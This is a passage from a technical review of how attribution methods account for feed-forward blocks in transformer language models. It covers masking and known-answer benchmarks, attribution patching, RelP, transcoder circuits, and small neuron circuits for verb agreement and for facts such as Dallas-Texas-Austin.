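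The feed-forward step in LIG divides credit among heads, not words. It can show that the block amplified what one head brought in, but it cannot separate two words that arrived through the same head. If one head brings in words A and B and a memory cell responds only to B's part, LIG still divides the credit between them according to the attention step, whereas the slope rule gives all of that cell's credit to B.

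## How much explanations change when the block is included

The simplest way to measure how much the feed-forward block changes an explanation is to compute attention maps with and without it and compare them. This comparison doesn't show whether the explanation gets better. To test that, researchers either mask the words that an attribution ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, or use sentences where they already know which word should matter.

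### Changes in attention maps

Kobayashi and colleagues computed each layer's attention map at four points: after the attention block, after the feed-forward block, after that block's output joins the residual stream, and after the next normalization. To compare two maps, they ranked the cells of each by size and calculated Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings. They report the change as 1 − ρ. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four items, for example, gives a change of 0.2.

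On 992 Wikipedia extracts, the feed-forward block changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalization changed them more, by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. The block had its largest effects in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. Other sizes and training runs of BERT gave similar results, as did RoBERTa and OPT.

The averages for BERT and GPT-2 may not be directly comparable. Almost half the cells in GPT-2's maps are zero both before and after the block, because no position can attend to a later one. If the rankings include every cell, as the formula suggests, these zeros would make GPT-2's maps before and after the block look more alike.

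Kobayashi's team measured the block's effect on individual words by subtracting the map before the block from the map after it. In "She loves math rather than engaging in", layer 3 of GPT-2 amplified the contribution of "rather" to the position of "than". When BERT filled in the blank in "Tokyo is the capital of ___", layer 12 amplified the contribution of "Tokyo" to that position.

One researcher then labelled the 50 most amplified pairs in each layer. Many were pieces of a single word or parts of a longer expression or name, which were less common among random pairs and random neighbours. Amplification correlated only weakly with a standard measure of co-occurrence (0.06 to 0.14), so words that often occur together don't fully explain the effect. This is roughly what we would expect if keys match phrases. However, the team chose its categories after looking at amplified pairs, and only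 one person did the labelling.

### How later steps undo the change

Much of this change disappears before the next layer, partly because the residual connection adds back the block's input, which in most layers is a vector more than twice as long as the block's output. The difference in length is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and the early layers of GPT-2, where the block changes the maps a lot.

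The other reason is normalization. The block's output has a few unusually large entries, and the learned scale in the next normalization tends to shrink exactly those entries. For example, suppose word A's part of a vector is (3, 0) and word B's is (2, 0), so A leads. The block adds 20 to the second entry of B's part, which makes it (2, 20) and puts B far ahead by length. If normalization then multiplies the second entry by 0.05, B's part becomes (2, 1), with a length of 2.2, and A leads again. (The divisor is the same for both words, so the example leaves it out.)

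Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much these entries matter by ignoring the 1% with the smallest learned scale, about eight of 768. In BERT, the block's average effect on the maps then dropped from 0.21 to 0.09. In GPT-2 it almost vanished, falling to 0.02 from 0.15. A map computed directly after the block therefore exaggerates the block's effect on what the next layer receives.

But these maps measure only the length of each word's contribution vector. If the block changes that vector from (3, 0) to (0, 3), its length stays the same, but later layers may treat it quite differently. The small changes that remain after normalization are therefore a poor guide to how much the block affects the final prediction.

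### Masking words in BERT

A masking test works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and record the probability of its answer.
2. Score the words with an attribution method and mask the top K%.
3. Run the model again and record how far the probability falls.
4. Repeat for other texts and other values of K, and average the falls.

The average fall in probability is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". If masking lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the fall is 0.35. A larger AOPC suggests that the method found words the model relied on. Modarressi and colleagues replaced words with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them, because BERT's original training included many texts with that token.

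They tested BERT models trained for four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). The AOPC scores were:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
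| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the block | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Adding the block to GlobEnc improved the score on every task, but only by 0.005 to 0.035. ALTI, which leaves the block out, still did much better than the extended GlobEnc on SST-2 and HateXplain. On those tasks, how a method measures each word's contribution mattered more than whether it included the block.

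GlobEnc improved more on a different test, in which the team trained a new BERT on only the highest-scoring 20% of words (40% for tasks with two texts). Including the block in the attribution raised the new model's accuracy from 72.4% to 79.0% on SST-2 and from 70.4% to 75.2% on MNLI, but only from 84.0% to 85.0% on QNLI. This test measures whether the chosen words are enough for a model to learn the task, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them.

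DecompX has by far the highest scores, but unlike GlobEnc, it includes the feed-forward block, carries whole vectors between layers, divides up constant terms and continues through the classification head. Removing one of these features at a time gives a better idea of what each contributes. Without the block, AOPC fell by 0.133 on SST-2, 0.102 on MNLI and 0.066 on HateXplain, but by only 0.001 on QNLI. On QNLI, masking the highest-scoring words reduced the model's accuracy slightly more when DecompX left the block out (to 56.0%) than when it included the block (to 57.5%).

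The block made a larger difference in DecompX than in GlobEnc on three of the four tasks. One possible reason is that GlobEnc measures vector lengths after the second normalization, when much of the block's effect on them has disappeared. DecompX keeps the vectors, so it can also use changes in direction.

Removing the classification head did more damage than removing the block on SST-2, QNLI and HateXplain, and about the same on MNLI. Some of that damage may come from losing the sign of each word's contribution. Without the head, DecompX has no score for each class, so Modarressi and colleagues ranked words by the length of their vectors. A length is never negative, so a word that counts against the predicted class can rank as high as one that counts for it, and masking that word would raise the class's probability instead of lowering it. Removing the constant terms had little effect, and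 AOPC rose slightly on three of the four tasks.

### Masking words in larger models

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13b-chat with prompts about facts and with sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Deleting the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the probability of the correct answer much more than deleting those chosen by gradient or attention methods. In a separate test, they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, and all methods did about equally well, with attention methods slightly ahead.

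Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method, LTP, carries the output-matrix column for the answer backwards through the model. It divides credit equally between the two readings of a gated cell and also passes credit through the attention weights, which DePass holds fixed. To mask a token, they replaced its embedding with zeros. The score is the area under the curve when they keep only the top tokens minus the area when they remove them, so higher is better:

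| Method | Includes the block | Facts | Questions about a paragraph | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | n/a | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | no | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Attention in the last layer | no | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | no | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | yes | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | yes | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

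LTP scored highest on all three tasks, but the table doesn't show that including the block is the reason. Plain attention weights from the last layer beat DePass on every task, and average attention came close to LTP on questions about a paragraph, where the answer is in the text and finding it may depend mostly on where attention reads from. Reviews spread their evidence over many words. Jantsch and colleagues think LTP does well on reviews because it credits control (attention weights and gates) as well as the vectors being passed on.

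They also varied how much credit went through the vectors and how much through the attention weights and gates. On prompts about facts, results were best when 50–70% went through the vectors. This supports giving the gate some of the credit, although they changed the balance in attention and in the feed-forward block together.

The results for DePass are harder to reconcile. Hong's team found that it was better than last-layer attention at identifying the tokens whose removal mattered most on factual prompts. Jantsch's team found the opposite with prompts from the same collection, but they used a different Llama model and set embeddings to zero, whereas Hong's team deleted tokens and joined the rest into a new prompt. Such differences can evidently change which method ranks higher.

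Hong and colleagues also used masking to improve answers. They put a false statement in the prompt and trained a linear classifier to detect, from the model's internal vectors, when the text was misleading the model. They then used DePass to trace the classifier's score back to individual tokens and masked the tokens that contributed most. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of factual questions correctly without the false statement and 10.2% with it. Masking with DePass raised this to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masks each token based on the classifier's score at that token's position. DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models and two sets of questions.

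The comparison gives good reason to trace a signal back to words. A position's vector can look misleading because attention brought in information from words elsewhere, and masking the token at that position would then miss the source. But the comparison tests the whole tracing method, including tracing through attention, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the feed-forward block.

### Problems with masking tests

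In any erasure test, the prediction may change simply because the masked text is unusual. Masking one word at a time can also miss the importance of words that support the same answer. Modarressi and colleagues give the example "The movie was great and amusing", where removing either "great" or "amusing" may leave the predicted sentiment unchanged. Masking several top words together avoids this problem if both words rank near the top.

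Some researchers use "soft" tests, which treat each attribution score as the probability of keeping a word, to make masked texts less unnatural. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests are seriously flawed because a method with higher average scores keeps more words, so the output stays closer to the original even if the scores are meaningless. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the keeping test. Integrated gradients kept about 18 words and got 0.089, while attention kept about 17 and got 0.052. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, getting 0.138 and keeping about 62 words.

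Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a set target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which lowers the average to about 0.26 without changing the order. If every method has the same target, they all keep the same number of words on average.

After this correction, random scores did worst on the keeping test, averaging 0.427 over five datasets in Llama. Most other methods fell between 0.487 and 0.505, and no method was clearly best in both Llama and Mistral. In Mistral, random scores still did about as well as integrated gradients on the test that removes high-scoring words. Huang and Chan also found that methods mostly beat random scores only when the target was above one half. They could not tell whether the model needs many words for context or the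 methods put the top words in the wrong order.

This criticism does not apply to the tests by Modarressi's and Jantsch's teams, which mask the same share of words for every method. It applies to newer work that uses the uncorrected soft scores, such as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). HETA has a further advantage in any masking test because its formula includes how much the output changes when each word is masked.

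Masking a word and rerunning the model also changes the attention weights. DecompX and DePass explain the original run with its attention weights fixed, so they could describe that run accurately and still predict the effect of masking poorly. Huang and Chan therefore propose a second version of their test that keeps the original attention weights.

A similar mismatch arises when an attribution explains a logit but the test measures a probability. A word can raise the probability of "cats" by lowering the logit of "birds", but an attribution of the "cats" logit does not count this effect. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that LTP misses such effects.

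### Sentences with a known answer

Arras and colleagues avoided masking by using sentences where grammar determines the answer. They took about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. At least one noun of the opposite number always comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should agree with "keys". They found the subject with an automatic parser and attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using only sentences where the model chose correctly.

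Their main measures include the mean reciprocal rank. If the subject has the highest score, the sentence counts as 1, if it is second as 1/2, and if it is third as 1/3. The averages were:

| Method | Traces credit through the block | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | no | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | yes | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
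| AttnLRP | yes | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient times input | yes | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | n/a | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit stops at the feed-forward block but was the best method on both GPT-2 models. AttnLRP clearly did better on the Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since most components of the two model families are similar.

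Carrying credit through the feed-forward block cannot by itself explain AttnLRP's advantage on Llama 3.2 1B, because ordinary LRP does this too and did worse than ALTI-Logit. Attention is a more likely source, since AttnLRP also passes credit through the attention weights, which LRP and ALTI-Logit treat as constants. Llama's blocks are gated, and the two versions of LRP may also treat the product inside them differently. But AttnLRP also beat LRP on the base version of BERT, which has no gates, by 0.705 to 0.637.

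Part of ALTI-Logit's drop may simply come from the special token that opens every Llama input. In sample explanations for Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit assigned high attribution to this token, and whenever it ranks above the subject, the subject can score at most 1/2. GPT-2's inputs seem to lack such a token, since the shortest are one token shorter than Llama's.

The comparison between methods also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, LRP assigned 36.7% of its positive credit to the subject, slightly more than ALTI-Logit's 34.2%, but ALTI-Logit more often ranked the subject first or close to it.

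This kind of test needs correct labels. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues used the first subject in each sentence as the label, even if it belonged to a different verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, and Arras's team got 0.81 with corrected labels. That difference is larger than the one between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model.

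Even with correct labels, the test works only if the model relies on the subject. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also shows that the verb should be plural. If a model used "these", a faithful attribution would credit that word, but the benchmark would usually count this as an error. Known-answer tests may therefore reward what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, unless people have confirmed by other means that the model uses the expected word.

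Pramanik and colleagues built a different known-answer test by joining a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question. Credit on words in the science passage that point to the answer raises the score, and credit on the story lowers it. Attention rollout scored below zero on all four models, between −0.39 and −0.52. But integrated gradients, which covers the feed-forward block, also scored below zero, between −0.28 and −0.41. The size of the scores is hard to interpret because HETA's reach 5.10, although total credit is defined to sum to one and no score should exceed 1.

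### An important block can leave the ranking unchanged

Earlier experiments showed that disabling feed-forward blocks can badly damage a model's recall of facts, but adding the block to GlobEnc barely improved its scores on masking and known-answer tests. These results are compatible because those tests depend mostly on how the method ranks the words by importance.

Suppose again that, through attention, "Dogs" contributes 4 to the logit of "cats" and "chase" contributes 2, and that the feed-forward blocks add another 4. If the blocks amplify both words in proportion, the totals are 6.7 for "Dogs" and 3.3 for "chase". An attribution that skips the blocks leaves 40% of the logit unexplained, but still ranks "Dogs" first and gives it two-thirds of the credit among the words. If the blocks respond only to "chase", the totals are 4 for "Dogs" and 6 for "chase", so "chase" ranks first.

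Even a block that hardly matters can change how words rank. If two words have scores of 3.1 and 3.0, a block that adds 0.2 to the second word's score reverses their order. A masking test may not detect this change, since the order of the top two words makes no difference when the test masks both together.

The effect of skipping the block therefore depends on what the explanation is for. If the blocks mostly amplify what attention has already collected, leaving them out may barely change which words are highlighted. Even if the highlighted words stay the same, the explanation may omit a large part of how the model arrived at a logit.

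The masking comparisons that add or remove only the block used BERT classifiers. The tests on Llama compare methods that also treat attention differently, so they cannot isolate the effect of including a gated block on the ranking.

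## Tracing predictions to feed-forward neurons inside the model

Scores for input words can show that "Dogs" mattered for predicting "cats", but not which parts of the model connected the two. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of components and the connections between them that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task.

Early research on circuits produced few findings about feed-forward blocks. Elhage's team built most of its framework on models without them. The influential paper *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn, but it mostly described attention heads. Later searches included feed-forward blocks but usually treated each one as a single component. GPT-2 small has 12 such blocks with 3,072 memory cells (neurons) each,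 so finding that block 9 matters does not show what its cells compute.

### Direct contributions and what they miss

The simplest way to score a single neuron, as with any other component, is to multiply its output by the output matrix's column for the predicted word. This method, called direct logit attribution, needs only one run of the model.

As Jantsch and colleagues point out, it misses whatever later layers do with the cell's output. Suppose the column for "cats" is (1, 0). A cell in layer 3 has a coefficient of 2 and the value (0, 1), so its direct contribution to "cats" is 0. A ReLU cell in layer 8 has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 0). The layer 3 cell gives it a match of 2, so it adds (6, 0) to the stream and raises the logit of "cats" by 6. Direct logit attribution assigns 6 to the cell in layer 8 and nothing to the one in layer 3, yet without the layer 3 cell, the layer 8 cell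 would have stayed silent. A method that follows credit backwards would give both cells 6. (Scores from different layers then overlap, so it makes no sense to add them up.)

The problem is worst in early layers. A cell at an earlier position contributes nothing directly to the next word, because only the stream at the last position reaches the output matrix. Arora and colleagues found with *ADAG* that the most important cell in the first layer is often at an earlier position.

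Activation patching captures indirect effects too, but it needs a separate run for every component. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 cells each, or about 459,000 in total, and each cell has a separate coefficient at every position in the text.

Another method measures how much each component contributes to the input of a later one. Chen and colleagues ranked these contributions in GPT-2 small and compared them with links that earlier research had identified. Block 8 was the top contributor to block 9, as expected, but only the 27th to block 11. Of the six attention heads that supposedly feed block 8, one ranked 2nd and another 31st. They note that a contribution need not be causally necessary, so the rankings can neither prove nor refute a link.

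### Replacing the block with sparse features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which imitate them with sparse features. If feature i has activity zᵢ and output vector bᵢ, it contributes

zᵢ × (bᵢ · aⱼ)

to the input of a later feature j at the same position, where aⱼ is the input vector of feature j. (This leaves out normalization.) For example, with an activity of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, the contribution is 1. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If feature j uses ReLU and is active, its activity equals its total input, and credit passes through it unchanged.

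We could do the same calculation with ReLU cells, using the value of one and the key of the other. Transcoders make it easier because few features are active at once, so there are few terms to examine. They also avoid the product inside gated blocks, since each feature has one input vector, while a gated cell has two.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps imitate the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and all later ones. A feature that would otherwise reappear in successive layers then needs only one node, which shortens the chains of features. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their actual values, so that all paths between features are linear. The resulting attribution graph links the input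 tokens, active features and candidate next words, with each link weighted by how much one contributes to the other.

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head read from that position. In the sentence about Lee and Evelyn, the main step is arguably that the head reads from "Evelyn" rather than another position, and the graph would not explain why.

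Transcoders also only approximate the block. The one that Ye and colleagues tested explained 64% of the variance in the block's output. An attribution graph includes the rest as error nodes, so the contributions still add up to the model's real output, but the part attributed to these nodes is left unexplained. How much this matters seems to depend on where the errors are. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied circuits of sparse autoencoder features for choosing singular or plural verbs in Pythia 70M. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance, while removing those for attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage.

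### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching approximates activation patching without a separate run per component. It runs the model on two prompts, computes the slope of the output with respect to every component on the original prompt, and estimates the effect of patching a component as

(activity on the other prompt − activity on the original prompt) × slope

For a block's output, which is a vector, this is a dot product. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component in the model.

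The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly the same between the two prompts, which normalization often prevents. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), and the model divides it by its length, 5, and uses the first entry of the result, 0.6. Patching changes the stream to (−3, 4), so that entry becomes −0.6, a change of −1.2. The slope at the original point is 0.128, so the estimated change is only 0.128 × (−6) ≈ −0.77. Holding the divisor at 5 gives −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact here because both vectors have length 5.

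RelP, short for relevance patching, follows this idea. It keeps the formula but replaces the slope with a coefficient from relevance propagation, which holds such divisors constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to pick the right name. The other prompt in each pair swaps the two names. The correlations were:

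| Model | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
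| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

In most of these models, attribution patching works well for attention outputs and badly for feed-forward outputs. In GPT-2 large, its estimates for feed-forward outputs are unrelated to the real effects. The error must come from the normalizations and activation functions in later layers, because the slope is taken from the block's output, after the block's own activation function. In GPT-2 small, the error is especially large for the first feed-forward block, which acts as a kind of extended embedding for the whole model.

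RelP fixes most of this, but the experiment covers one task, and the correlation is lowest in the largest model, Qwen2 7B. The gain in Gemma 2 2B is small because attribution patching already did well there.

### Which components the methods disagree about

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method ranks components. It covers 12 combinations of models and tasks, from picking names in GPT-2 small to arithmetic and science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. In one version the method ranks attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks and the input, and in another it ranks the connections between them.

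To score a ranking, the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components and gives all the others the activity they have on a second prompt with a different answer. Let D be the logit of the original answer minus that of the other answer. The faithfulness of the circuit is

(D with the circuit − D with nothing kept) / (D of the full model − D with nothing kept)

If D is 4 in the full model, −4 with nothing kept and 2 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The main score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. A random ranking gets about 0.25.

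Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking by gradient descent. Every component has a score, and at each training step the method draws a random budget k. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, and sets each component's activity to

weight × own activity + (1 − weight) × activity on the other prompt

The method then adjusts the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly. Because k changes at every step, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size. After a single step, the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients, so the difference between the two methods comes from further training.

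The average results for ranking heads and blocks on the validation prompts were as follows. *Matryoshka Attribution* added the compactness score, which measures how often the circuit still favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activity times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
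| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| DBM, an earlier method that learns which components to keep | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

In the version with connections, Matryoshka attribution leads the public leaderboard with 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A perfect match at every circuit size would score 1, so these scores don't mean that Matryoshka attribution's circuits match the model several times better. Scores rise above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, which makes the reduced model's logit difference larger than the full model's. Matryoshka attribution also trains on the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. On compactness, which cannot exceed 1, its lead over integrated gradients nearly disappears.

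The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did, but ranked feed-forward blocks quite differently. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP and patching one component at a time, agreed with Matryoshka attribution on both. Only 32 of the 1,057 components in Llama 3.1 8B are feed-forward blocks, so the quality of a ranking seems to depend heavily on a small share of the components. This fits the correlations for attribution patching, which also failed mainly on feed-forward outputs.

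RelP's low score is surprising because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that it was the best attribution method on the same benchmark. Rezaei Jafari's team had also found that RelP correlated almost perfectly with patching on the names task in GPT-2 small, but the version in *Matryoshka Attribution* scored 0.25 on that task, no better than a random ranking. Part of the reason may be how it treats attention. Rezaei Jafari's team let credit flow through the attention weights as usual, while Arora and Wu's version holds them constant. A variant in *Matryoshka Attribution* that appears to restore this path scored 1.41 on the same task, but it averaged only 0.85 over all tasks, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

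### Circuits made of memory cells

Many researchers turned to autoencoders and transcoders because they thought a circuit made of the model's own neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to choose between "have" and "has". They scored components on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. On 40 new pairs, they left only the highest-scoring components unchanged and set the others of the same kind to their average activity.

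Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the blocks' output vectors to represent neurons. Circuits made of memory cells were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of those entries. This is because each active cell adds a multiple of its value vector to the output, and that vector usually has nonzero numbers in every entry. A single active cell can therefore look like thousands of active entries.

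Circuits of cells still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features when integrated gradients was used, but this difference disappeared with RelP. About 200 cells, or 0.04% of the total, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing just those cells with their averages removed nearly all of it. Attention kept working normally in these tests, so the 200 cells don't fully explain how the model chooses the verb.

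Rezaei Jafari and colleagues seem to contradict this. In Pythia 70M, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on similar sentences, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But they followed an earlier study's procedure, so their "neurons" are probably entries of output vectors rather than memory cells. The models also differ greatly in size.

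*Matryoshka Attribution* compares neurons with autoencoder features more broadly, on four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks in Llama. With integrated gradients, average compactness was 0.60 for neurons and 0.57 for autoencoder features. So neurons were at least as good a basis for small circuits, and they need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error.

A mechanism can be complicated even when it involves few neurons. When Arora and Wu's team also selected connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. A person could read descriptions of 200 neurons but could not follow that many connections.

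Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller circuit in Pythia 1B, a model with about 131,000 neurons. They used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject of sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet", then tested the top-ranked ones in two ways. Replacing their activity with its average should weaken the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing it with their activity on "The keys to the cabinet" should push the model towards a plural verb.

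The number of cells needed to pass both tests at 50% fell from 42 at training step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose and fell again. In the final model, 18 cells and a single attention head carried the main signal, and the same circuit worked on other sentence types and on Wikipedia text. Accuracy hardly reflected these changes. It was already 99.0% at step 2,000 and was 94.8% at the end of training. The attention heads that carried the signal also changed during training, so a model can keep an ability while the parts that implement it change.

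These cells fit a version of the memory view in which a key detects a category and a value makes it available to later layers. However, the distinction between singular and plural applies to thousands of nouns, so a small circuit for agreement does not imply that a fact about one subject also needs only a few cells.

### From Dallas to Austin

For facts, Arora and Wu's team used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers had found separate groups of features for these steps in one of their own models with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the cells of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

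1. They added up the five highest logits for the next token and used RelP to divide the total among the cells.
2. They kept the cells that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257.
3. They read automatically generated descriptions of these cells and picked 23 with clear meanings.
4. They sorted the 23 into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
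5. They multiplied the coefficients in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's answer.

Changing any group except "state" changed the top answer in the expected way. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step and that small groups of its original neurons take part in it. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and picked the factor for each group. The other 234 neurons remain mostly unexplained.

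Thirteen of the 23 neurons work through negative coefficients, so looking only at the texts with the highest positive activations would have missed what those 13 do here.

The descriptions also count against the idea that each cell stores one fact. Of the two cells in the "Dallas" group, one is described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A cell in the "say Austin" group favours words ending in "un". The descriptions may be incomplete, since they come from the texts that activate a cell most, but none of these cells looks like an entry for Dallas or for the link between Texas and Austin. It seems more likely that each cell contributes something fairly general and the combination singles out the answer.

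The team then studied the most important cell of the "say a capital" group, cell 8,079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions in the set. They varied its coefficient from zero to twice its normal size. In most questions, this change alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single cell can therefore have a large effect on factual answers without storing any of the facts. This one appears to help determine what kind of answer the model gives to questions about many different states.

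Sorting cells by hand is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation. *ADAG* automates the sorting. For each cell, it lists how much every input token contributed to the cell's activity and how much the cell contributed to each candidate answer. It then groups cells with similar lists, and a language model describes each group. A second model tests each description by using it to predict the group's scores. On the capitals task, descriptions written by people and by the language model did about equally well at predicting which input tokens mattered (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), but the language model's were better at predicting the effect on answers (0.81, compared with 0.65).

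### Different examples use different cells

A circuit averaged over many prompts may not describe what happens on any one of them. Li and Subramani therefore extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. Each circuit contained the highest-scoring 10% of components. They then measured what share of a typical circuit's components appear in at least half of the circuits for the same task.

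When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the median share was 89% with integrated gradients and 78% with RelP. But the circuits for different tasks were similar, largely because they contained the same feed-forward blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, feed-forward blocks are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own (the average difference was 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP), so we learn little about a task by finding that a whole feed-forward block matters for it.

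For individual cells, the result was reversed. Removing a task's own cells did much more damage than removing another task's cells. But only about 4% of the cells in a typical prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits.

This is consistent with the small circuits for agreement. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, so 4% of that is roughly 900 to 1,400. Removing the recurring neurons eliminated about 51 points more of the original accuracy than removing a random set of the same size, although the effect was weak for logic problems and for picking names. A small core of neurons can thus account for much of a model's performance on a task, while each prompt also involves thousands of others.

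The circuit also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits from integrated gradients and RelP shared only 16% of their combined cells. For heads and blocks, the overlap was 23%, while the circuits integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Learned features may not solve these problems, since Li and Subramani found preliminary signs that circuits of features have similar weaknesses.

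Each science question requires different facts, so we would expect low reuse of neurons across questions if every fact had its own neurons. We would expect it equally if every fact used a different combination of thousands of shared neurons. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to switch off the neurons that matter for one fact and check whether the model can still recall other facts that involve some of the same neurons.
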